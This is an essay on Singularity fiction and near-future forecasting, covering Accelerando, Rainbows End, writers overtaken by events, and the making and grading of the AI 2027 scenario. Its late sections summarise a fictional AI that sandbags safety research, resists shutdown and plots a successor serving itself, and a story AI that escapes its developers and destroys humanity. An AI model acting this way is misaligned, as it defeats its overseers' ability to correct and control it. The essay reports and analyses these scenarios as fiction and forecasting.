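The first story is set in the 2010s. Manfred Macx travels around Europe giving away business ideas, and companies and admirers provide whatever he needs in return. Much of his thinking happens in software agents that he reaches through his glasses. In Amsterdam he gets a phone call from a group of spiny lobsters. Researchers have copied their nervous systems into a computer, neuron by neuron, and the lobsters have escaped onto the internet and want to get away from people. Manfred finds them work running an automated factory in space. He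 insists on an employment contract, because companies will soon be copying humans and the lobsters will set the precedent.

His daughter, Amber, escapes her mother by selling herself into slavery to a company that a trust fund owns on her behalf. She goes to Jupiter, becomes a queen, and sends a copy of herself to the stars. When the copy returns, she learns that the Amber who stayed at home married, had a son and died bankrupt, and that the courts hold her liable for the debts. The son, Sirhan, is a historian who lives in a balloon city in Saturn's atmosphere.

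Between scenes, Stross inserts bulletins comparing human and machine thinking power. In the first, women give birth to 50,000 babies in a day, and factories produce 250,000 motherboards, each with about a tenth of the processing power in the lowest estimate for a human brain. The day's machines equal 25,000 brains, half the number of babies. According to the bulletin, the machines will overtake the babies in 14 months, which is correct if the processing power produced each day doubles in that time.

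Three years later, in Stross's second chapter, the 45,000 babies born each day represent 10²³ MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and 30 million new microprocessors represent the same. These figures don't fit the earlier ones. They would make each chip about 300,000 times as fast as those made three years before, and each baby's brain about 20 million times as fast as the earlier estimate. The number of births is also far below the real one, which was nearly 400,000 a day in the 2010s. But readers are likely to remember that the machines were behind and have now caught up.

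Stross then places the Singularity soon after the solar system's computing power reaches one MIPS per gram of matter, a threshold he calls critical. But the gram is an arbitrary unit, so there is no reason for anything special to happen at one MIPS per gram rather than two.

*Accelerando*, the most famous novel about living through the Singularity, also sends its main characters away for the crucial part. When the change peaks in the fifth chapter, the copies of Amber and her friends are light-years away, on a starship the size of a drinks can. Readers learn what the characters are missing from bulletins, which the LessWrong essay *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story* reprints. Mercury has been turned into computers that orbit the sun, and eight out of ten people have joined the new civilization. By the end of the chapter, it contains minds "a trillion or more times as complex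 as humanity". Outsiders can't really know what is happening inside it, because far more computation happens there than anyone could send out.

The characters return to the consequences of the Singularity. Humans can't take part in the new economy, Economics 2.0, without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". The minds that run it, which people call the Vile Offspring, keep producing simulations of historical figures and sending them to Saturn. Each newcomer receives a leaflet explaining where they are. It lists four guesses about why the Vile Offspring do this, including the study of history, entertainment and revenge, along with an admission that nobody knows. Stross can give the leaflet's contents in detail because humans wrote it for other humans.

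### The cat

Stross does make one superhuman mind a character. Aineko is Manfred's robot cat, which he and his wife, Pamela, keep upgrading. In the last chapter, Aineko wants to know whether to trust a message from the far edge of an alien network. It plans to show the message to a copy of Manfred inside a sealed simulation, let out only a yes or no answer, and then destroy the simulation and the copy. Manfred asks it to spare the copy. Aineko replies that a copy who would survive by answering yes would have a reason to lie, and that something hidden in the message could get out through any survivor.

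This is good reasoning, but a careful human could have done it. Aineko's superhuman ability lies in predicting people. It claims to have caused Manfred and Pamela's divorce because Manfred was idle when he was content. After Manfred's young clone kills the cat's body, Manfred concludes that Aineko chose everything it said to make the family react exactly as they did, including the killing. Stross never shows how Aineko works this out. He writes the family's behavior and then has Manfred attribute it to the cat, so Aineko's plan can't fail.

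In a comment on the LessWrong essay, Stross explained something the essay had missed: Aineko is also the narrator, and the human survivors in the last chapter are simulations it is running for its own purposes. This gives *Accelerando* the same excuse as *Golem XIV* for being comprehensible, since a superhuman narrator who wanted human readers would have to tell them a story they could follow. But it also means the apparently hopeful ending, in which Manfred and Pamela walk off together, is probably false.

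### Writing about something else

Stross resented having to deal with the problem. Joshua Raulerson, in *The Punchbowl and the Fishbowl* (2013), quotes him calling the Singularity "this enormous turd that Vernor Vinge crapped into the punchbowl of sf writing". Stross thought writers could either ignore things that size or "spread them around and use them as fertiliser".

Raulerson argues that Stross, Egan, Cory Doctorow and others chose to carry their stories through the Singularity instead of avoiding it. They know that describing the indescribable is a contradiction, but they joke about it and carry on. The leaflet on Saturn fits this description well, with its instruction that readers who suspect they are fictional characters must contact the city immediately. Raulerson thinks the old kind of science fiction, with its earnest and checkable claims about real future events, may now be possible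 only on a very small scale.

If these writers aren't predicting, they may be describing the present. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, reads the Singularity as an "elastic metaphor" for the hopes and anxieties of the early 21st century, and often for capitalism. In his view, the frightening posthuman agent is frequently a version of the financial derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. *Accelerando* supports this reading in several ways. Manfred sets up companies that own one another and follow rules written in computer code. The leaflet lists forming a limited liability company as a crime, along with slavery, and compares signing a contract with an Economics 2.0 entity to giving your bank details to an email swindler.

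The statistician Cosma Shalizi goes further in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). He says the Singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. It brought unpredictable technical growth, upended human life and created markets and bureaucracies, which are vast, inhuman systems that process information. Science fiction, he writes, has placed "a pale mirage" of this in our future. By that definition, Victorian novelists had already followed their characters through the Singularity. But Shalizi admits that markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent as we experience intelligence, and Vinge expected a wall only because he expected a smarter mind. The Singularity may therefore be an accurate metaphor for markets without helping us understand such a mind.

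Pawel Frelik, reviewing a 2012 anthology of Singularity stories in the Los Angeles Review of Books, was surprised that so few conveyed real strangeness. He was sure of only one, "Nightfall", which became the sixth chapter of *Accelerando*. In it, Amber wakes inside an alien computer whose builders have gone, and has to bargain with a runaway business scheme that looks like a slug. Frelik thought the difficulty was presenting a new order that feels alien but stays comprehensible. "Nightfall" manages this partly by being hard to follow, and few readers would put up with that for a whole novel.

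### How much of it is a forecast?

Readers still argue over which visions of the Singularity are plausible, though Frelik also suggested that if nobody can extrapolate past it, one vision is as good as another. In *Accelerando*, advanced civilizations stay near their own stars because any mind that left would lose its fast connection to the others. The LessWrong essay objects that a single exception would be enough to fill the galaxy with self-copying probes. Another reader argued that even traders who care only about the next moment would value a distant star, because they could sell their claim to someone who would hold it for the moment after that, and so on until the probe arrived. Neither objection requires knowing what the traders think about, and together they make Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would colonize space look stronger.

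Fourmilab, which admired the novel, found its scenario essentially the same as Ray Kurzweil's. The Stone City (2005), which did not, said that Stross had brought Kurzweil's timetable to "a juddering, revenant sort of life". The novel's dates roughly agree with Kurzweil's. The leaflet chapter takes place in the 2080s, at least a billion seconds (about 32 years) after the Singularity. That puts the event in the 2050s or earlier, and Kurzweil's date was 2045. But according to a bulletin in the novel, nobody is sure when it happened, "or indeed if". Vinge, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, listed Stross's and Kurzweil's books as examples of a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years and people argue about when it began.

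The first chapters are easier to check. According to the LessWrong essay, most of the technology in chapter 1 could just barely be built when the essay was written, which makes Stross about a decade early. He was more accurate about what living with cheap, limited machines would be like. Willison (2023) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's complaint that no novelist had foreseen a period before the Singularity when millions of people would use, at almost no cost, machines that were, say, 0.01% intelligent. Stross had partly foreseen it: Manfred's hotel shower tries to chat about football, and he haggles with a talking suitcase over the price of another suitcase. But Stross got the order of abilities wrong. His lobsters can run a factory in space but speak broken English learned from *Sesame Street*, whereas real AI systems wrote fluent English years before anyone would have put them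 in charge of a factory.

These hits and misses concern the world before superhuman minds arrive, where Vinge's Law doesn't apply. For the period afterwards, Yudkowsky has been more explicit than most novelists about what a story can claim. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares to argue against building superhuman AI, includes a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its developers and destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares predict the ending but present the steps as one invented route, since a real superhuman AI would probably find a better route than any they could think of.

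None of the novels forecasts even that much about superhuman minds. *Accelerando* is most convincing about the people those minds overtake. In the first chapter, Manfred takes in more than a megabyte of text a day to stay current, and refuses to have children because "even a twenty-year commitment is too far to plan". By the eighth, he has returned from years as a flock of pigeons, and his unplanned daughter is running for office on a promise to evacuate the solar system. She is buying about eight outfits for the campaign so that she looks respectable to voters who are afraid of the unknown.

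## Why is the near future hard to write about?

Vinge thought nobody could realistically extrapolate to the far future, yet he found far-future novels much easier to write than near-future ones. One reason is that nobody alive today will learn whether a story set in the year 12,000 was right, while anyone can compare a story set 20 years ahead with the news. Stross, in *Author Charles Stross on Why Scifi Matters More*, adds that a far-future setting protects the writer from current events, because in a story set in 2400, the events of 2016 are as remote as those of 1916.

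A novel also takes a long time to reach its readers. According to the novelist S. Andrew Swann, Stross estimated that at least two or three years pass between the idea and the printed book, and more often four or five. Suppose a writer starts a novel set ten years ahead, and it comes out five years later. If it stays in print for ten years, its setting will be in the past for the last five. If faster change meant that the writer could predict only three years ahead, the writer could not have foreseen even the world in which the book came out.

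Stross concluded that nobody could currently write near-future science fiction. Swann replied that he didn't see how the situation differed from any other time since the genre began.

### The fogbank

In 2004 *Popular Science* published Jonathan Worth's report *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?*, about writers who thought the near future was getting harder to write about. Worth found a "crisis of confidence" in the field. Most recent stories were fantasy, alternate history or space operas that skipped over how their civilizations had developed from ours. Only a few writers were trying to imagine the next few decades, including Stross, who was then revising *Accelerando*. "We're staring into a fogbank," Stross told Worth, adding that people knew nothing about where they were going except that they were going there very fast.

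Stross had plenty of information about current research. His uploaded lobsters came from an article about scientists in San Diego who had built an electronic copy of part of a spiny lobster's nervous system. Worth tracked the scientists down and learned that the part had 14 neurons. One biologist had spent 25 years figuring out how they worked, and the team had needed two more years to reproduce them. Stross knew which way the research was heading, but he couldn't tell from the article whether a whole lobster would take ten more years or a hundred.

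Worth's main evidence about the field as a whole was a survey by Judith Berman, an anthropologist who also writes fiction. Worth described it as covering stories published in 1999, but Berman's essay, reprinted in Strange Horizons, covers 13 issues of *Asimov's Science Fiction* from late 1999 to the end of 2000. Of the 86 stories, a third were set in the past or entirely concerned with it. Others were set in futures full of old-fashioned things, such as pioneer homesteads on distant planets or an interstellar cold war between two superpowers. Only a quarter were what Berman called "real futures", which dealt with current issues or at least felt contemporary, and most of those expressed anxiety about technology. In *Fantasy and Science Fiction*, where about half the stories were fantasy, real futures made up 13% of all stories.

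Berman wrote that such stories were becoming rare, but she had counted only one period, so her figures can't show a decline. She thought they were rare because many writers, especially those born in the baby boom after the Second World War, disliked the present and felt that it had slipped out of their control. She wrote, "We can't imagine the future if we can't even look at the present." By her account, these writers needed more interest in the internet rather than better foresight.

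### Keeping ahead of Google

Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) is set in San Diego in about 2025. Robert Gu, a famous poet, has recovered from Alzheimer's thanks to new medicine and must return to high school to learn how to live in a world that changed while he was ill. People wear computers in their clothes, and their contact lenses can cover any scene with virtual images. Gu joins some elderly former professors who want to stop a company from destroying the university library, without realizing that he is also helping a conspiracy to develop mind control.

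The company wants to digitize the library by shredding its books. Machines pull the books off the shelves and tear them up, and the scraps fly down a tunnel lined with thousands of tiny cameras. Computers can then put the pages back together from the pictures.

Vinge took about five years to write the novel, and in that time he heard that Google had started scanning library books. He told Locus in 2008 that a near-future writer always risks a story that looks silly by the time it goes out of print, but he had been afraid events would make this one silly "before I even turned it in!" He kept revising to stay ahead of the daily news and changed the emphasis of the library plot.

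He also used what he called "future-proofing", the methods science fiction writers have developed to stop real events from undercutting a story. In one scene, a character says he thought people had already digitized the books, and another explains how the new project is different. The exchange works whether or not Google finishes digitizing books. If it does, the first character is right and the second has an answer, and if it gives up, the first character is misinformed.

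Writers can future-proof a story only against events they can imagine. In *ActuSF's Interview Vernor Vinge (VO)*, Vinge said that a near-future writer more or less knows the book will contain "ludicrous errors" while it is still on sale.

Vinge kept the shredder partly because it would horrify librarians. He also pointed out that it solved a copyright problem, because destroying the original leaves only one copy. But in Farrell (2006), *Shaun Farrell interviews Vernor Vinge*, he said that events would almost certainly overtake the idea "well before 2025", since he hoped that scanning without damage would keep improving.

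In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled on a similar scheme in a case authors had brought against Anthropic. The company had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away, to build a digital library it could use to train AI. The judge found this part of the company's conduct lawful, partly because each digital copy had replaced a printed one. Vinge's joke about copyright had become a legal argument in 2025, the year he set the novel, though he had expected that part of the book to be out of date by then.

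### The novel's 2025 and the real one

In *Revisiting Vernor Vinge´s “predictions” for 2025*, Daniel Lemire (2015) compared the novel with reality about halfway to the year it is set in. The table takes five features from Lemire's list and a sixth, government control of chips, from Vinge's interview with ActuSF.

| In the novel's 2025 | In the real 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People see virtual images over almost everything, through contact lenses | Companies sold headsets and smart glasses, but few people wore them all day | Miss |
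| Many people earn small sums from casual work for online networks | Millions drove, delivered or did small tasks through apps | Hit |
| Driverless cars drop off one passenger and go to the next | Driverless taxis did this in some cities | Partial hit |
| Medicine has mostly cured diseases like Alzheimer's | Some drugs slowed Alzheimer's slightly, but none cured it | Miss |
| There are no newspapers, even online | Newspapers had lost many readers but still published in print and online | Miss |
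| The government controls part of every legal computer chip | Governments had nothing like this control | Miss |

The score depends on which features are chosen. Lemire's list also includes constant internet connection and very little privacy, both of which were close to the truth.

Several of the misses are about timing. Metavert's *Rainbows End* finds that people who buy the latest devices already show the novel's habits, such as rules about when using a wearable computer is rude, even though the hardware is far from a contact lens. Driverless cars exist but are rare. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that their leading American operator, Waymo, has a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the city's cars. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987. A novelist who knew about that car could have predicted the technology correctly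 but been decades off on the date.

Vinge's most important miss, which isn't in the table, was AI as a cheap product that students use for their homework. According to MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* (2006), schools in the novel teach "Search and Analysis" as the core skill of the economy, and swarms of human analysts sift through thousands of theories for the security services. In the real 2025, hundreds of millions of people typed their questions into a chatbot. Vinge had thought about AI for longer than almost any other novelist, but the only possible AI in the book is a mysterious trickster called Rabbit.

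Lemire didn't notice the gap in 2015 either. He wrote that digitizing books had made surprisingly little difference, since few people care about old ones. He asked whether AI would eventually dig through them and report back coherently, and answered, "Maybe." Within eight years, chatbots trained partly on books were doing something close to that.

Rabbit also raised the problem of Vinge's Law, because the novel takes place just before the Singularity or at its start. Vinge never reveals what Rabbit is. He admitted to Farrell that it was a little unrealistic for someone hiding from the authorities to always look and act like the same rabbit. A being clever enough to escape modern surveillance would remove every pattern from its behavior, so neither Vinge nor his readers could recognize it from one scene to the next.

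Vinge told SFmag (2012) that *Rainbows End* had been much more difficult to write than "True Names", his 1981 story about computer networks. The novel's broader scope may explain this, since "True Names" is short and mostly extends one trend, while *Rainbows End* also tries to cover biology, communications and politics. The difficulty is therefore not clear evidence that the future had become harder to predict, even though *Rainbows End* looked only about 20 years ahead and "True Names" more than 30. Vinge hoped to write a sequel and thought it might be wise to wait ten years, but he never published one.

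### Gibson and Stross

William Gibson coined the word "cyberspace" in 1982 and made his name with novels about a high-tech future. Michigan Public's *William Gibson Says Today's Internet Is Nothing Like What He Envisioned* (2020) describes how he has since set his books closer and closer to the present. He said in io9's *Why is Science Fiction Going Back to the Near Future?* that this was because reality had become science fictional.

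Events still disrupted Gibson's novels after he began setting them in the present. He was 100 pages into *Pattern Recognition* (2003) when terrorists destroyed the World Trade Center, and he had to rewrite the book's world and its characters' histories. In 2016 he was working on a novel set in present-day San Francisco when Donald Trump won the presidency. In Penguin Random House's *William Gibson Unravels the Creation of His New Novel AGENCY*, he recalls looking at the manuscript the next day and realizing that its world no longer existed. When *Agency* came out in 2020, that part of the story took place in an alternate 2017 in which Trump had lost, which later events could not make outdated because readers already knew it hadn't happened.

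Stross had the opposite problem, because his story came true. In *Halting State* (2007), set in 2017, orcs with a dragon rob a bank inside an online game, and the investigation leads to spies who use games to coordinate. Stross said in Locus' *Charles Stross* (2008) that all but one of the novel's devices were already possible or in production. He followed it with *Rule 34* (2011), and his publisher expected a third book, *The Lambda Functionary*, in 2014.

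Stross gave up on the third *Halting State* book after newspapers reported in December 2013 that the US National Security Agency had sent agents into World of Warcraft and Second Life. He complained that almost the only parts of *Halting State* that hadn't yet happened were Scottish independence and the use of quantum computers to break codes (Giant Freakin Robot, *Author Charlie Stross Says The NSA Rendered His Next Halting State Novel Moot*). Scotland was also due to vote on independence in September 2014, and he saw "simply no point" in starting another thriller set there until he knew the result.

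That record would please a forecaster, but a thriller writer needs the crime to surprise readers, who by 2014 could have read about it in the newspaper.

Most of the events that disrupted these books were political. Besides the attack, the American election and the leak about the spy agency, a British election spoiled another of Stross's projects. Futurismic's *The near future is not amenable to fiction writers* quotes him calling the coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats an "utterly unprecedented realignment". None of these events required accelerating technology, and a novelist writing about the 1940s in 1938 would have had at least as much trouble. On this evidence, Swann was right that the difficulty was old.

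### Mundane science fiction

Some writers responded by trying to make the near future more believable. In 2004 the novelist Geoff Ryman and a group of young writers produced the Mundane Manifesto, which renounced technologies they thought unlikely ever to exist, and ruled out aliens and faster-than-light travel. Times Higher Education's *Putting the science back into fiction* traces the manifesto to a workshop where Ryman's students knew their science, leaned left and worried more about climate change than about intergalactic travel. The British magazine Interzone later devoted an issue to the idea. Its editorial, Tidhar, Yarbro and colleagues' *Mundane-SF*, also ruled out time travel and parallel universes, and compared these rules to those the Dogme filmmakers had agreed to follow.

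Ryman wanted the restrictions to make writers think about how people would live. In Locus' *Geoff Ryman* (2011), he called the result "total social change". He complained that television shows have ships flying between the stars but leave society mostly unchanged.

A book that follows the rules and avoids the impossible can still go out of date. The rules probably increase that risk, since they push stories toward Earth and the next few decades. A Mundane writer must also decide which technologies are unlikely, which is itself a forecast. Stross told Locus in 2008 that the Mundanes were right about one thing, that science fiction took too many stock ideas for granted. His examples were faster-than-light travel, "elves at the bottom of the garden", and AI and the Singularity. AI is now an everyday product, so a writer who had given up all of these in 2008 would have left out the technology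 that mattered most.

The blog essay *It's Almost Obligatory* (2005) argues that the manifesto mostly described a change in taste that was already happening, as readers stopped needing spaceships and funny aliens if a story explored how technology would change people's lives. If so, some of the field was moving toward the near future around the time Worth reported that most writers were avoiding it.

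### Writing while AI changes

Justin Feinstein began his novel *Your Behavior Will Be Monitored* in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it was due out in April 2026. Much of it consists of chat logs between Noah, an advertising executive, and an advanced AI called Quinn. Feinstein told Publishers Weekly (*The Singularity Is Just Weird*, 2026) that he had to revise the book heavily several times to keep up with real AI. During a late draft, his brother-in-law sent him a clip of himself posing as a job candidate and trying to throw off an AI interviewer with difficult answers. Feinstein thought it was cool, then realized he would have to cut something like it from his book.

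His four years fit Stross's estimate of how long a novel takes. They also show why AI is awkward for novelists even when forecasters predict the right event and get only the date wrong. An error of two years may be small for a forecast, but two years is enough time for something a novelist invented to become part of someone's real job interview.

Ken Liu dealt with this by inventing very little technology for his thriller *All That We See or Seem*, whose heroine is a hacker with special skills in AI. He told ChinaTalk, in *Ken Liu on AI and Freedom*, that the technology in the book either exists already or needs only slight scaling up. In a 2025 interview with Connecticut Public, he said that science fiction writers can almost never meaningfully predict the future, and that their job is to construct its mythology. He gave the example of *Frankenstein*. People don't read it to learn how to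 make a living creature out of corpses, but they still bring up the creature in arguments about new technology.

Swann, who had once told Stross that nothing had changed, now says he finds it too hard to imagine a realistic future. In a later post, he explains that technology or events will probably overtake a novel while he is writing it. He worries about this even with the fantasy he sets in the present, so he states in the text that the year is 2025. But he also says he last published science fiction more than ten years ago, well before chatbots became popular, so recent AI can't be why he first stopped.

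Stross's latest plans are similarly hard to interpret. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), he said that *Halting State* and *Rule 34* "came alarmingly close to reality", and he called *Rule 34*, in which an AI without consciousness meddles in people's relationships, a near miss at predicting today's language models. But he insisted that science fiction writers are entertainers who "sometimes" predict correctly by accident. He is now writing space opera, which is weak evidence that AI drove him away from the near future, because he has been struggling with one of the new novels since 2015 and its setting goes back to a story he published in 2009.

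Of these four writers, only Feinstein directly describes recent AI overtaking a book. Other novelists in the same Publishers Weekly article chose subjects that the news is less likely to overtake. Forrest Brazeal's *Paradox, Inc.*, for example, is about a company that sells time machines to consumers. Brazeal drew on his experience of the cryptocurrency bubble, so the investors' behavior can be realistic even though the machine is impossible.

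### Taste, markets and politics

Even if writers did turn away from the near future around 2000, they may have had other reasons. Robert J. Sawyer, a Canadian science fiction writer, thought readers wanted comfort. Slashdot's *Is Science Fiction About The Future Anymore?* quotes him as saying that people were looking for worlds where good and evil are clearly separate. This would explain the popularity of fantasy even if writers could foresee as much as before.

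Sawyer also said that science fiction had always been about the present. Doctorow (2007) made a similar argument in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*, using the example of George Orwell turning 1948 into *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. If they are right, Gibson's move to the present changed the settings of his novels more than their subject.

Politics has pushed writers both away from the near future and toward it. The 2016 election wrecked Gibson's draft, but Ken MacLeod, a Scottish writer known for far-future space opera, told io9 that he had turned to the near future because he was furious with the present. He then wrote *The Execution Channel* (2007), published three years after Worth's report.

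Publishers also affect which novels appear. Stross said in 2025 that he had ended one long series because its sales were falling, and that publishers now seemed to want standalone books. A count of published novels therefore reflects what editors were willing to buy as well as what writers felt able to imagine. Berman assumed that the editor of *Asimov's* bought the best stories he saw, but she had no figures for the ones he rejected.

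The writers' own accounts are good evidence about particular books, since Vinge knew why he rewrote his library scenes and Feinstein knew why he cut his. But writers whose books were never overtaken by events have less reason to give interviews about it, so these accounts can't show how common the problem is. Testing whether fast-changing technology drove the whole field away from the near future would require repeating Berman's count for every decade and sorting the stories by subject. If it did, writers should have stopped setting stories about computers in the near future sooner than stories about marriage or old age.

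## What do written scenarios offer that forecasts do not?

A novelist who sets a book in the near future has to commit to one version of it, and later events can contradict that version. In his talks, Vinge described several scenarios without asking anyone to believe in any one of them. A scenario is a detailed account of a possible future that people use to explore that future without treating it as the expected outcome.

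The method is older than Vinge's talks. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell described a future in which oil-producing countries forced prices up sharply. By the time prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, Shell's managers had already thought about what they would do. A 1972 forecast that oil would probably stay cheap might have been reasonable, but it would have left them unprepared.

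In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) also used oil prices as his example. He told an audience of computer specialists not to trust any extrapolated trend, however sophisticated, or any "single grand projection". He advised them to work out a variety of believable scenarios, decide what symptoms each would produce, and watch for those symptoms. He admitted that this "does not cover the space of all surprises".

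Three of the scenarios in that talk came from asking whether exponential growth in computer hardware might collapse, level off, or continue long enough to produce superhuman minds. The collapse would come with little warning, because much of civilization depends on similar chips that a single event, such as an electromagnetic pulse, could disable together. As a precaution, Vinge suggested encouraging hobbyists who build things without semiconductors.

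### Vinge's ranking

In the September 1998 exchange with Finney and others, Vinge described three possible futures: no Singularity (or none that anyone can recognize), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. He ranked a hard takeoff as most likely and no Singularity second. He placed two other outcomes equal third: computers that amplify human intelligence, and "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually form something like a single organism. Vinge hoped for a gentle takeoff but ranked Metaman, the gentlest of these outcomes, only equal third, so he was not simply ranking the futures by how much he liked them. He gave no probabilities, however, which makes the ranking hard to score.

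To explore the possibility that no Singularity comes, Vinge imagined being asked in 2050 to explain why its absence had been obvious all along. His explanation was Murphy's Counterpoint, his suggested limit on software. In this history, the Year 2000 bug was just the first famous failure of many. Because he started from the outcome, he had to name a cause, and from that cause he could tell what to watch for, such as repeated disasters in large software projects.

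He also listed symptoms of an approaching Singularity. The most effective research organizations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers, and technology would put people out of work permanently instead of moving them to other industries.

### If the Singularity does not happen

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, explored a future without a Singularity at length, although he still thought a Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He did so because nobody can plan for events after a Singularity if they are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", so plans that reach more than about fifty years ahead are useful only if the Singularity never happens.

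Vernor Vinge called the first decades of a future without the Singularity the Age of Failed Dreams. Software projects meant to exploit better hardware fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers stop wanting better hardware, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Materials science then stagnates for lack of new computers. People have superb audiovisual entertainment and enormous databases that nobody can properly use. In 2040, elderly nerds in retirement homes are still asking where the Singularity is.

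Vinge wrote three scenarios that extend this future over thousands of years. In "A Return to MADness", states again threaten one another with huge nuclear arsenals under the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In "The Golden Age", the population falls peacefully and everyone becomes well off. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly destroy civilization and survivors rebuild it. Vinge feared that "The Wheel of Time" was much more plausible than "The Golden Age".

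He drew a policy from these scenarios that doesn't depend on knowing which one will happen. Humanity has only one civilization to learn from, so it can't safely find out which risks are deadly. Self-sufficient settlements in space would have separate histories and could share what they learned by radio. He therefore urged people to reject any big human spaceflight program unless it first aimed to cut launch costs at least tenfold.

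The Age of Failed Dreams scenario has an easily checked symptom, which is that demand for advanced hardware dries up. By 2026, companies were instead spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers.

### How AI 2027 was made

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is much more detailed than any of Vinge's scenarios. It follows a single course of events until the story splits in two. Kokotajlo and Lifland developed the scenario with Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, a student specializing in chip production forecasts. Scott Alexander, who had reviewed *The Age of Em*, rewrote it to make it more engaging.

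In a shorter scenario published in August 2021, Kokotajlo had predicted training runs costing $100 million, American limits on chip exports to China, and models that reason through a problem in text before answering. He overestimated how effective AI propaganda would be. This is a good record for one scenario, though people remember the scenario partly because it did well.

The team began with forecasts. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started over.

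They also ran tabletop exercises, games in which people act out a crisis. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people. It begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The team chose this date, then about two years away, because it was the last part of their story "that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction".

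Most of the games ended with superintelligence. All of them included cyberattacks, some included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalated to world war. Games with the same starting position ended very differently, so the written story is one of many the team could have told from that position.

### A vote in October 2027

The scenario's leading company is the fictional OpenBrain, which builds a series of AIs to speed up its own research. In early 2026, Agent-1 speeds up the company's progress in algorithms by 50%. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments still take computing power and coding is only part of research. By September, Agent-4 is better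 at AI research than any human, and the company makes a year's progress in algorithms every week.

Agent-4 wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It plans to design a successor that will serve it instead of OpenBrain. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if it had been putting some of its ability into doing that work badly. Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the press, and in October a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

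The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee continues at nearly full speed because it fears losing to China. Agent-4's successor makes a deal with a Chinese AI, robots take over the economy, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off, and humans stay in control, though very few of them hold most of the power.

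The AI Futures Project compares writing the last parts of AI 2027 to predicting "the chess moves of a player who is much better than us". Vinge's Principle implies that nobody can do this reliably. The team tried anyway, because the project would have lost much of its value if it had stopped at the claim that a superhuman AI would find some way to win. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote out the steps in their story about Sable, but they presented those steps as invented and only the ending as a prediction. In AI 2027, even the ending depends on a choice that humans make.

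The story also depends on Agent-4 making a mistake, because the committee would have nothing to vote on if the AI hid its sabotage perfectly. Vinge solved a similar problem by making the Blight one of the less impressive Powers.

The title of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* makes it look more certain than its writers were. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely year for human-level AI, but a note in the scenario puts their median dates between 2028 and 2035. They also thought the AI progress they described in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

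### Grading a story

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025, and in December MIT Technology Review checked some of those for 2026, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports. The table combines both sets of results.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
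| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's revenue in 2026 | $35 billion | Anthropic had nearly reached this by October |
| American stock market in 2026 | Up 30% | Up by less than 30% |
| Protest against AI in Washington in late 2026 | 10,000 people | None that large |

Forecasts of electricity use, data center spending, coding and hacking were also largely right. As in the AI Digest survey, AI's abilities were easier to forecast than its effects.

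Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how far the world had progressed through the scenario, and from this that it was moving at 65% of the predicted pace. In AI 2027, AI automates all coding about 21 months after publication and reaches superintelligence after about 33. At 65% of the pace, these milestones would come after about 32 and 51 months, in late 2027 and mid-2029. This correction assumes that the world is following the scenario, only more slowly, which the early speed-up from AI made doubtful.

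The speed also depends on how the graders calculate it. Averaging the 15 numerical predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead. The forecast of how much AI speeds up research scored badly mainly because they had lowered their estimate of what the speedup was at the start of 2025. The non-numerical predictions leave even more room for judgment. One reader pointed out that the scenario has companies updating their models "frequently" but doesn't define the word.

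Others have divided the same story into different sets of predictions. The *AI 2027 Tracker* counted 53 and found after a year that 27 were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four were behind. Most of the rest were only beginning to show or not yet testable. The tracker also concluded that the risks were arriving before the abilities expected to produce them. Johannes Haus, a consultant, used 66 predictions and until late 2026 put progress at about 70% of the scenario's pace.

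A more serious criticism is that benchmarks use tidy tasks with clear answers, unlike much real research. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the length of software tasks that AI systems can do 80% of the time was growing at almost exactly the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared AI 2027 with data on real work inside two AI companies. At the same success rate, the scenario implied tasks 111 times as long as OpenAI's models were handling and 114 times as long as Google's. An error that made the scenario's original graph too steep may explain part of the gap, but not a factor of 100.

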